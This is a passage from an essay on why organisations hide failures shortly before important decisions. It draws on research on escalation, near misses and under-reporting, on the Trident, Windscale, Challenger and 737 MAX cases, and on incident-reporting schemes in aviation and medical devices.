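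Białek and colleagues had a sample about 50% larger than Staw's, so chance is not a very convincing explanation for the missing effect. But Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it wasn't part of his hypothesis and might affect memory. The step may matter a good deal for real project managers, who have usually defended their choice in front of a board and would have to contradict what they said there to admit failure.

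Other recent work is consistent with a smaller or more conditional effect. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to negative feedback when it came with a financial loss and when they were responsible for the first investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers published their plan in advance, found partial support for Staw.

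The evidence for proposed remedies is no stronger. One idea is to judge managers by how they reach decisions instead of by results, so that they have less need to rescue a bad choice. A 2021 attempt to replicate the original evidence for this approach failed, according to *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in the replication atlas kept by the open-science group FORRT. Escalation is a plausible reason for sticking with a bad project, but the evidence is too mixed to say that people who choose a project will generally keep putting money into it when it is failing.

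### When a near miss looks like a success

A manager can also fail to report a problem because he thinks things went well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and people who worked in the space programme to assess the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed because of a design flaw, or survived the same flaw by luck (a near miss). Participants rated the manager about the same after the near miss as after the success, and worse after the failure.

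In another of their experiments, participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it through a storm that might disable it. Those who knew that earlier drives through storms had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, although this knowledge should have changed their estimate of the danger only slightly. Sociologists use a related term, the normalisation of deviance, for how NASA engineers came to accept warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger was lost.

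An engineer may sincerely record a good test because the engine survived its firing with a late valve. In the model of companies that may have nothing to disclose, such near misses make silence more likely to be innocent and also harder to interpret. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin reported in 2012 that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, but more willing to take risks when it was described as a disaster avoided. These findings also come from judgements about short invented cases, and experienced engineers have much more information about why a system survived.

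### Why a low count can be a bad sign

Employees often keep quiet about workplace injuries. Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident under-reporting among employees*, surveyed 425 workers in five industries with above-average injury risks. For every accident that workers had reported to their employer, they recalled about two and a half that they hadn't. The gap was wider where workers thought that the organisation cared less about safety or that supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. The ratio is only a rough guide, because people may misremember minor accidents and the survey had no independent record to check their answers against.

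Probst and other colleagues have also found more under-reporting among workers who felt insecure in their jobs. Job insecurity and a pending contract are different situations, but both give workers a reason to worry about what happens after a report. A 2008 study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti found that employers under-report too. Construction contractors left many injuries out of the records they kept for the US workplace safety regulator, and those with a poor safety climate left out more.

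The worst workplaces can have the best accident figures if they report the smallest share of their accidents. Amy Edmondson came across this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two teaching hospitals. She expected well-led units with good working relationships to make fewer errors.

Over six months, medical investigators in her study counted errors by reviewing patients' charts and collecting reports from staff. A survey also asked unit members about their nurse manager, their colleagues and how the team worked. Unexpectedly, units whose members rated their leadership more highly had higher rates of detected errors. The rate in the highest unit was about ten times the rate in the lowest.

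Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors, and were not necessarily making more of them. A second researcher then observed the units and interviewed their staff without knowing the error rates or survey results. He found large differences in how openly people discussed mistakes. In some units nurses treated errors as a normal part of difficult work that they needed to talk about, but in others they expected blame. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

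For example, suppose staff in an open unit make 20 errors and report 80% of them, while staff in a fearful unit make 40 and report 20%. The official count would be 16 for the open unit and 8 for the fearful one, so the fearful unit would appear twice as safe despite making twice as many errors.

Eight units are too few to confirm Edmondson's explanation, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. Some of the better-led units might have had patients who were harder to treat, or made more mistakes for other reasons. In 2009, Hutchinson and colleagues published a much larger comparison of English acute hospitals. Its results are consistent with her explanation, since hospitals with higher incident-reporting rates also had better staff-survey results on safety culture. It found no apparent link between reporting rates and hospital death rates.

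A minister choosing between two engine companies therefore can't reliably tell which engine is safer from the number of failures each company has reported. She would learn more from a count made independently of the companies' staff, such as an inspector's count from the raw test data, and from comparing it with what each company reported.

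## What happened when a failure threatened the next decision?

Researchers can't put a real missile programme or airliner at stake in an experiment, so the evidence on large decisions that follow a failure has to come from history. In each of the four cases below, people learned of a failure or dangerous flaw while a decision that mattered to them was still pending.

| Case | What went wrong | Decision still open | Who wasn't told |
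|---|---|---|---|
| Trident, 2016 | A test missile malfunctioned | A vote in Parliament on new submarines | MPs and the public |
| Windscale, 1957 | A reactor fire released radioactivity | A change in US law on sharing nuclear secrets | Parliament and the public, who got a rewritten inquiry report |
| Challenger, 1986 | Hot gas had damaged booster seals on earlier flights | The next morning's launch, and the booster maker's next contract | The officials with the final say on the launch |
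| Boeing 737 MAX, 2016 | Flight-control software had become more powerful | How much training pilots would need | The regulator's group that set the training |

### The missile test before the Trident vote

In June 2016 HMS Vengeance, one of the four British submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles, fired an unarmed missile off the coast of Florida. The submarine had come out of a long refit, and the firing was the last step in certifying the boat and its crew. According to The Conversation, the missile should have flown along a US test range to the southern Atlantic, off the west coast of Africa.

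The missile didn't get there, and ministers refused to say why. On 22 January 2017, the Sunday Times reported that it had veered towards the United States. The next day, according to the BBC, an unnamed American official described the malfunction to CNN, but the British government would neither confirm nor deny that a malfunction had occurred.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Trident missile testing* (2017) records the views that two well-informed outsiders gave on 24 January about the failed missile test, though neither had seen the test data. Admiral Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, thought there had been a minor fault in telemetry, the data a test missile sends back. He thought the missile might even have been flying correctly when its controllers received inconsistent readings and brought it down to be safe. Michael Clarke, a defence academic who advised the committee,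 thought a guidance fault was more likely.

On 18 July 2016, about four weeks after the test, MPs voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines, as UK Parliament's *MPs debate the UK's nuclear deterrent* (2016) records. Theresa May opened the debate five days after becoming prime minister. She had heard about the test when she took office, according to the BBC, but she didn't mention it to MPs. When an interviewer asked her about it on the day the story broke, she wouldn't say whether she had known. CSIS's *UK PM Aware of Trident Malfunction* (2017) quotes her as saying that she had "absolute faith" in the missiles and that the debate had been about renewal.

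Labour's defence spokeswoman, Nia Griffith, accused her of a cover-up. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2017), the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, answers the charge for much of an afternoon without confirming that anything had gone wrong. He argued that ministers could discuss most subjects openly, but that the security of the nuclear deterrent was one of the few exceptions, and that governments had never given Parliament the details of these tests.

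There is a serious case for secrecy about a weapon that works by frightening people, but West told the committee that publicising the tests had been "very routine" and that, as far as he knew, the Navy had released film of every British firing in the previous 20 years. However, an MP who had attended the 2009 test remembered a media blackout. *Trident Testing* (Hopkins, 2017), a motion put down by a Labour MP, pointed out that a defence minister had given another MP details in writing in 2012. Fallon had already told the Commons, on 23 January, that earlier governments might have decided differently about publicity in "more benevolent times".

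Foreign governments also knew a good deal. Britain warns Russia before each firing so that nobody mistakes it for an attack, and West said the Russians used to send a ship to watch. He was sure they would know that the missile hadn't gone the full distance, so secrecy hid the failure from British voters better than it hid it from Moscow.

Fallon said that the government had told three senior MPs about the test in advance, including Julian Lewis, the chair of the Defence Committee. That notice could not have included the result. Lewis, a Conservative and a supporter of the deterrent, asked Fallon in the Commons whether he was claiming that nothing had gone wrong, which suggests that no one had told Lewis afterwards either. Lewis also offered to hear sensitive answers in a closed session the next morning, but Fallon declined to attend. His refusal is hard to explain if he was worried only about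 revealing information to an enemy.

West accepted that a worse fault might call for more secrecy. If the Navy had found that some substance in every missile had expired, he said, the government would have to think very hard about what to announce. This is sensible military advice, but it means the case for secrecy is strongest for the failures that MPs would most want to know about before voting.

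American ownership of the missile is another possible reason for the silence. Britain draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy, and the Americans run the test range and collect the data. The Conversation suggests that Washington may not have authorised Britain to release details, though it calls this speculative. Clarke mentioned press reports that the Americans had urged the British government not to say too much. A restriction of this kind could explain why ministers didn't discuss the cause, but it is a weaker reason for not admitting that the missile had malfunctioned at all, especially after an American official told CNN that it had.

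### Would the news have changed the vote?

Disclosing the failed missile test would almost certainly not have changed the result of the vote. The government won by 355 votes, so 178 MPs would have had to change sides. One Conservative, Michael Fabricant, said nobody in his party would have voted differently because of one test out of many. Another pointed out that the motion concerned the submarines, not the missiles they carried. Clarke told the committee that the missile had passed 161 tests in a row since 1989 before this one. A single failure after so many successes is weak evidence that the weapon doesn't work.

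In that case the government's silence is puzzling. The inequality for when hiding a failure is worthwhile implies that there is little to gain from hiding news that wouldn't change the decision, and West thought that anyone who expected this test to stay secret was "in cloud cuckoo land". A government that expected the news to come out and to leave the decision unchanged should have announced the malfunction. Few people would have noticed in June 2016, days before the referendum on leaving the European Union. West said the story would have been "lost in the ground wave".

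Perhaps ministers wanted more than just to win the vote. The opposition was split over Trident, with its leader voting against renewal, and a failed missile would have given him material for a debate that the government expected to go well. According to The Conversation, the political sensitivity of Trident just before the vote was probably the main reason for the silence. West imagined an adviser worrying about the effect on the referendum, although he told the committee that this was supposition. Fallon said only that "we" had decided to release nothing, so outsiders have had to guess at the motive.

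Fallon also said repeatedly that the government would never have put the motion to MPs if it had doubted the deterrent. He may well have been right about the deterrent. But his argument means that ministers, who wanted the motion to pass, also judged whether the failure was important enough to tell MPs about before they voted. Whether this was concealment depends on whether MPs were entitled to the result. Fallon recognised no formal right to it, but MPs were about to commit the country to four new submarines, and earlier governments had let them watch the successful tests.

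The decision stood, and Fallon had already cut the steel for the first new submarine by the time the story appeared. The silence gave the government a bad week, and West thought it cast needless doubt on a weapon that worked superbly.

### The test of January 2024

The Navy's next failed test is a rough check on how much the vote explains. On 30 January 2024 HMS Vanguard fired a missile after a refit of more than seven years. Breaking Defense's *UK admits Trident nuclear missile anomaly caused test misfire* (2024) repeats a report in The Sun that the missile should have flown 6,000 km but crashed into the sea yards from the submarine. The defence secretary, Grant Shapps, and the head of the Navy were on board, so they presumably learned of the failure at once.

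The government said nothing in public for three weeks. The Sun published its story on 20 February, and the Ministry of Defence then confirmed an "anomaly", as The Independent reported. The next day Shapps (2024), in *Statement on HMS Vanguard Demonstration and Shakedown*, told Parliament that the anomaly was "event specific" and had no implications for other missiles, and that the test had "reaffirmed the effectiveness" of the deterrent. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed that effectiveness after the test, a minister referred him to Shapps's statement, as Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024) records.

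Both governments emphasised that the submarine and crew had passed. Such a firing is mainly meant to certify the submarine, so by that criterion it can succeed even if the missile lands in the wrong part of the ocean. The public mostly think of Trident as a missile and would probably call the test a failure.

In early 2024 the government had no submarine-renewal vote to protect, yet it again kept quiet about a failed test until a newspaper found out. This suggests that habitual secrecy or embarrassment could explain some of the silence in 2016 too. However, ministers in 2024 admitted to the anomaly within about a day of the story, and might have planned to announce it later, whereas Fallon admitted nothing. Two failed tests are too few to separate the effect of a vote from everything else that changed in those eight years.

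### Windscale and the American Congress

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. On 10 October 1957 the core of one of its reactors caught fire during routine maintenance. The fire burned for 16 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, and released radioactive particles into the air. The authorities had to ban the sale of local milk, so nobody could have hidden the fire, but the government could control what people learned about its causes.

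An inquiry under William Penney, the physicist who had led Britain's work on the atomic bomb, started on 17 October and delivered its report to the Atomic Energy Authority on the 28th (Hansard, 1957). Between those dates the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was in Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists the exchange of information on nuclear weapons among the subjects he discussed with President Eisenhower. The US had severely restricted such exchanges by law since 1946, and only Congress could change that law. Macmillan wrote in his diary that publishing Penney's report as it stood might make Congress less likely to change it.

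On 8 November 1957, Macmillan told the Commons that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information" about the accident (Hansard, 1957). He was introducing a government paper that contained what he called a less technical version of the report. According to the Los Angeles Times, papers released thirty years later showed that he had told his Cabinet that publishing the original wouldn't be in the public interest. He had ordered it rewritten after members of the Atomic Energy Authority raised concerns about its findings, and officials had then tried to get back every copy in circulation. An Authority spokesman responded that the guidance had come from "a high political level" and mainly concerned what the Americans would think.

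Some Americans already knew the inquiry's findings, because British officials had given them to members of a US atomic energy team. The government still had a reason not to publish them. Eisenhower's officials wanted the law changed, but Congress had to vote on it, and members who opposed sharing secrets with Britain could have used a published account of how the British ran their reactors to argue against the change. In the terms used here, the government reported the findings to an ally in confidence so that it could avoid disclosing them to the legislators who would vote.

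According to the BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire*, the published version blamed human error, poor management and faulty instruments. Windscale was a military plant, so there was a fair case for keeping some technical details secret, and Macmillan did say that he was publishing a different version. But an MP who heard him promise the fullest possible information would not have guessed that he had judged the original unfit to publish. He concealed the rest by publishing only part of the account, and this worked mainly because the part he published was quite critical.

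The government had other audiences besides Congress. Alfred Robens, a Labour MP, reminded the House of the "export value" of British nuclear power stations and asked for an assurance that such an accident couldn't happen in them. Macmillan gladly gave it because the civil reactors had a different design. Another Labour MP wanted a wholly independent committee to investigate future accidents. Macmillan answered that nearly all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. People investigating an advanced technology tend to face this difficulty.

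Congress changed the law. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that, the following June, the US secretary of state told Macmillan the proposed amendments were satisfactory, though "not quite what we had wanted". The two countries signed an agreement on nuclear weapons in July 1958. Penney's full report might have stopped the agreement or made no difference.

### Challenger and the seals that kept surviving

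The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The seals were not supposed to be damaged in flight, but engineers found that gas had eroded one on the shuttle's second mission, in 1981, and found more erosion on later flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could kill people.

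On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They didn't want to fly with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, because that flight had shown some of the worst leakage. NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and during the break a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended a launch, over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew.

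The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to accommodate NASA because it was the only supplier of the boosters and was negotiating its next contract while NASA considered a second supplier. The commission also found that the senior officials who approved the launch hadn't known about the engineers' first recommendation or their continuing opposition. Marshall's managers had treated the question as settled at their own level.

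Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, started with much the same suspicion of calculated wrongdoing but came to reject it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she traced how engineers dealt with the seals on each flight. When they found damage, they analysed it, worked out why the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, and they could then accept slightly worse damage by the same reasoning. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers at Thiokol and Marshall repeatedly presented the damage at formal pre-launch reviews, so they hadn't hidden it. People higher up missed its importance partly because it reached them as one accepted risk in a very thick stack of paper.

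Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 better than a cover-up does. Thiokol also had little reason to gamble knowingly, since losing a shuttle would hurt the company far more than a delay would. Her account fits the evening before the launch less well, because the engineers who objected had not accepted the risk of launching in the cold. But their evidence was thin, since a seal had also leaked on a warm-weather flight. A manager could honestly have found it unconvincing.

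The contract may have changed what counted as enough evidence. A contractor normally had to show NASA that it was safe to fly, but as several of the engineers remembered it, their managers and NASA wanted proof that night that it was unsafe. A manager hoping to keep a customer could accept this reversal without deciding to hide anything. Challenger is therefore a better example of motivated judgement than of concealment, with the important exception of the objections that went no further than Marshall.

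Those objections came out because Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, spoke up during a closed session of the commission. Thiokol took him and Boisjoly off their normal work, and reversed McDonald's demotion only after members of Congress protested. The shuttle didn't fly again until September 1988. Thiokol redesigned the joint and remained the booster's supplier.

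### What Boeing's pilots didn't tell the FAA

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that thousands of pilots already flew. Boeing promised airlines that those pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without flight simulator training. Simulator sessions are expensive and take crews off the schedule. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training.

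The decision belonged to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that sets the minimum training for each type of airliner. The group had to consider MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing had designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to much lower speeds. The House committee found that, as early as 2013, Boeing employees had discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They proposed relabelling it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

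It matters when people learned of the problem, here as much as in AI incidents. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX learned in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed. He had already told the FAA otherwise, which until then was an honest mistake, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had then kept the change from the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The group left MCAS out of its 2017 training report, and it was also missing from pilots' manuals.

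Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS contributed to both crashes, which killed 346 people. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned what MCAS could do only after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and Boeing agreed in the settlement to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

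Responsibility for the concealment is harder to assign than the settlement makes it seem. The Justice Department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House committee found a much wider pattern of withholding information. When prosecutors tried the chief technical pilot for fraud in 2022, his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him, and the jury acquitted him. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the wider use of MCAS, but the staff responsible for training said they hadn't. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had told the FAA, even though the group making the decision didn't know.

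This case fits the inequality more closely than Trident does, with $1 million per aircraft at stake for one customer alone. The information could have changed the decision, the decision was worth a great deal, and a technical pilot could reasonably think the change to MCAS would never attract attention. The penalty turned out to be enormous, but it came because the software caused two crashes, and few people outside Boeing would have heard of MCAS if the sensors had kept working.

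### The cover-ups nobody knows about

Most of the evidence about concealment comes from cover-ups that failed, or whose files were later opened. Suppose that two industries each have 100 projects that suffer a serious failure shortly before a big decision. Organisations hide 10 of the failures in one industry and 80 in the other, and 4 of the hidden failures come out in each. A historian would find four scandals in either industry. Those cases would show that the incentive to conceal sometimes leads organisations to hide failures, but not how often.

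Prompt disclosures are even less visible. A company that reports a bad test early and loses the order doesn't face a public inquiry, so nobody can compare its behaviour with that of the companies that kept quiet. Adding more cases, such as the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo or Boeing's Starliner capsule, won't solve this, because those failures are publicly known too.

The known cases also had unusually severe consequences. Investigators with the power to demand documents searched the files on Challenger and the 737 MAX because people had died. An organisation that hid a flaw which never hurt anyone would rarely face such a search. The known cases therefore tend to make concealment look more dangerous than it usually is, and perhaps less successful.

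Large programmes always have a budget, a contract or an election ahead of them, so almost any failure will have happened shortly before an important decision. The timing of the Trident test looks suspicious because of the vote in July, but the submarine was due to finish its refit then anyway, and no such vote was pending during the silence of 2024. Timing is weak evidence of motive without evidence that the people who knew about the failure were thinking about the decision. Macmillan's diary shows this for Windscale, and Boeing's internal discussions show it for the 737 MAX. There is no comparable public evidence for Trident.

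Windscale suggests a better way to choose cases. Its papers became public under rules that release government files after a set period, not because of a leak or a visible death. A historian could start with a list of decisions, such as every major weapons purchase in a decade, and read the released files to see which failures officials knew about and whom they told. This would include honest disclosures as well as successful cover-ups, but it would still miss failures that people took care not to write down.

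## Do reporting systems in other industries bring failures out?

The public learned about the failed Trident test from a newspaper. It learned about the problems with the shuttle's seals and Boeing's MCAS software after people had died, and about the rewriting of the Windscale report when the government opened its files thirty years later. A reporting system is meant to reveal failures sooner and without relying on luck. Aviation, medicine and computer security have all had such systems for years.

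Most of the evidence about reporting systems concerns the number of reports. A scheme can persuade people to report twice as often without preventing any accidents. A high count can also make a workplace look more dangerous than it is. In Edmondson's study, the hospital units with the most detected errors may simply have been the most open about them. Finding out whether a scheme has made anyone safer requires counting injuries or accidents independently of the scheme.

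### The main design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Someone designing a reporting system has to decide who receives the reports, whether to make them compulsory, whether to include near misses, who may know the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is made.

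A regulator that receives a report can order a repair or impose a fine. People more readily trust a body that can't punish them, but such a body can only pass on what it learns. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make their own work look bad.

Governments usually require organisations to report deaths and other severe harm, and leave near misses to voluntary schemes. Mandatory reporting works only if the rules clearly define what organisations must report. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that there were defects, or that the defects affected safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had raised. The engine company's lawyer used the same tactic in asking whether a valve that closed late had "failed".

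A reporting system that leaves out near misses discards most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Anonymity protects reporters from retaliation, but it also means nobody can contact them to clarify a report. Many schemes instead collect reporters' names and promise to keep them confidential.

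| Scheme | Who receives reports | Compulsory? | Near misses? | Who knows the reporter's name? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, voluntary scheme | NASA | No | Yes | NASA, for a short time | Safety warnings and research |
| Danish aviation, 2001 law | The regulator | Yes | Yes | The staff who handle reports | Analysis, safety campaigns, retraining |
| US medical devices | The regulator | Yes, for manufacturers and hospitals | Some malfunctions | The public can usually see the manufacturer's name | Recalls and other regulatory action |
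| US data breaches, state laws | Often the state's attorney general | Yes | Generally no | The public can often see the company's name | Investigation and penalties |

How much blame a report attracts probably matters as much as any of these choices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems, whereas the workers Probst and Estrada surveyed had reported fewer than a third of their accidents. A bird strike may leave damage that somebody has to explain, but the pilot is rarely to blame for it.

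### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting incidents and promised not to discipline people for what they reported. Few people used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains why they were wary. In 1968 the agency had offered immunity to people who reported near collisions. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it had to abandon the reporting scheme. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out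 data they had given it for a study.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the programme, because NASA researched aviation safety and could not discipline pilots. NASA sets the policy and handles the reports, while the FAA pays for the programme and grants the immunity. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and according to Eisenbraun, reports rose about tenfold.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form and sends it to NASA. If a reviewer finds that it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it, with her name, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators. Otherwise an analyst reads it and may phone her for more detail. The analyst then detaches the strip bearing her name, mails it back to her as proof that she reported, and removes anything else that could identify her.

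Analysts aren't allowed to check a report with anyone except the person who filed it. Reynard, the scheme's director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aim is to learn why people make mistakes, which usually only they can say. More than 70% of the reports revealed human error.

Sending reports to a third party also helped because the FAA, which ran air traffic control, had failures of its own. Controllers filed more than 40% of the early reports. One pilot flying near Las Vegas reported that a controller had assigned him an altitude of 3,500 feet among mountains where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

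### How much immunity is enough?

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA can't use a pilot's report as evidence against her. Transactional immunity also protects her from punishment for the event, even if the FAA learns about it from somebody else.

The original scheme gave both generously. If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA generally waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. The agency's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver in 1979. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

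Pilots and controllers protested that people would stop reporting. The chairman of the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA also questioned Bond's figures. He said that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

They compromised on a narrower waiver. It now protects only the person who reports, who must report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence. Under the terms Reynard quotes, she also can't use it if the FAA has found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can record the violation and waives only the fine or licence suspension.

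Reporting did not collapse as predicted. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), annual reports rose from about 3,000 in the scheme's early days to 32,000. Air traffic grew over those years and more people heard of the scheme, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the waiver, but they suggest that people will report without blanket immunity. Reynard thought that a scheme might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

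Aviation safety specialists have since developed a more general rule, called "just culture", for deciding whom to protect. GAIN Working Group E, which included airlines, unions and regulators, rejected a complete amnesty because employees wouldn't find it credible and some unsafe acts deserve punishment. Under one test it describes, a person is probably blameless if someone equally competent and well-motivated could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

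ASRS has produced more reports, and some of them led to repairs or new procedures. Nobody has shown how many accidents it has prevented. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the scheme had saved lives, but he admitted that it is "impossible to document a non-event". Bond said that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from it that they didn't already know. They were hardly neutral judges, though, because the scheme also collected complaints about the FAA.

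Pilots can also report only what they know about. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals, so before the first crash no airline pilot could have warned NASA about what the software might do. A reporting scheme for pilots won't reveal what only the manufacturer knows, unless the manufacturer's own staff use it.

### Denmark makes reporting compulsory and safe

Publicity can reduce reporting, as a small example from Danish aviation shows. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation regulator, describes how freedom-of-information law forced the agency to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped sending the regulator extra information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

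In 2001, Denmark's parliament unanimously passed a law requiring pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report flight safety incidents within 72 hours or risk a fine. In return, the authorities can't prosecute or discipline them over what they report, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and makes it an offence to breach their confidentiality (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024).

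The rules also make silence risky when two people know about the same event. Suppose a controller lets two aircraft fly too close together. One of the pilots has a duty to report it, and the controller is protected from the consequences of his report only if she reports it too. In the inequality for when hiding is worthwhile, the law raises the chance of exposure (q) and removes most of what a person loses by coming forward.

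Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) shows that reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75% in the first two years compared with the old system. The regulator also began to receive reports of kinds of air traffic incident that nobody had reported before. It received 3,617 reports in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, so most of the increase came at the start.

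Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the secrecy together, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference. The fall after 1997 suggests that secrecy was important, but it leaves the public with only an anonymised annual report.

The most direct Danish evidence on safety is about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Early reports showed many potential cases, and in autumn 2002 the regulator started a campaign to prevent them. It found that the problem was mostly in leisure flying, and at a single airport with a complicated layout. Christensen lists 23 incursions in private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

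The scheme appears to have found a hazard and reduced it, which is encouraging, but the figures come from the reports themselves. The campaign probably made pilots more likely to recognise and report an incursion at first, which could explain the jump in 2003. Some of the later fall might be due to people losing interest in reporting, though that is less likely because total reports did not drop off over the period. The figures also cover only one type of incident in one small country, and they don't measure accidents.

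The European Union adopted a similar combination, first in a 2003 directive and then in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and their employer has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the organisation finds a real or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. Managers therefore can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason to say nothing, as managers did with the late valve.

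The regulation bars employers from penalising staff for what they report, and limits what governments can do about unintentional violations that they learn of only through a report. It doesn't protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* points out that the US has no equivalent general duty. ASRS partly fills that gap.

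It is hard to say whether the regulation has reduced accidents. Fatal airline accidents in Europe were already very rare, and the rules took effect in every member state at once, so there is no obvious group of countries to compare them with.

### Medical devices and the reports that few people could see

Pilots who use ASRS report on themselves, while the main reporters of US medical device failures are companies still trying to sell the devices. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in the FDA's central system.

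The FDA warns that the device reports in its database may be incomplete, late or wrong, and advises against using them to calculate how often a device fails. The database doesn't include the number of devices in use, so a reader can't tell whether a hundred reports about a heart valve come from a thousand implants or a million. The manufacturer usually writes the report and decides whether to call the event an injury or a malfunction.

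A larger gap lasted for about two decades. From the late 1990s the FDA allowed some manufacturers to report well-known problems, except deaths, in periodic summaries instead of one by one. This was reasonable, because staff learned little from reading repeated accounts of the same fault. But the summaries went into files that the public couldn't search.

Christina Jewett reported in a 2019 Kaiser Health News investigation that the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. The FDA ended the hidden reporting programme in 2019 and released the old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

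The manufacturers had reported these events under an arrangement the FDA had agreed to, so they weren't concealing anything from the regulator. But a surgeon who searched MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen a tiny fraction of the problems and had no reason to suspect there were more. If the low count reassured her, she would have been better off without the database.

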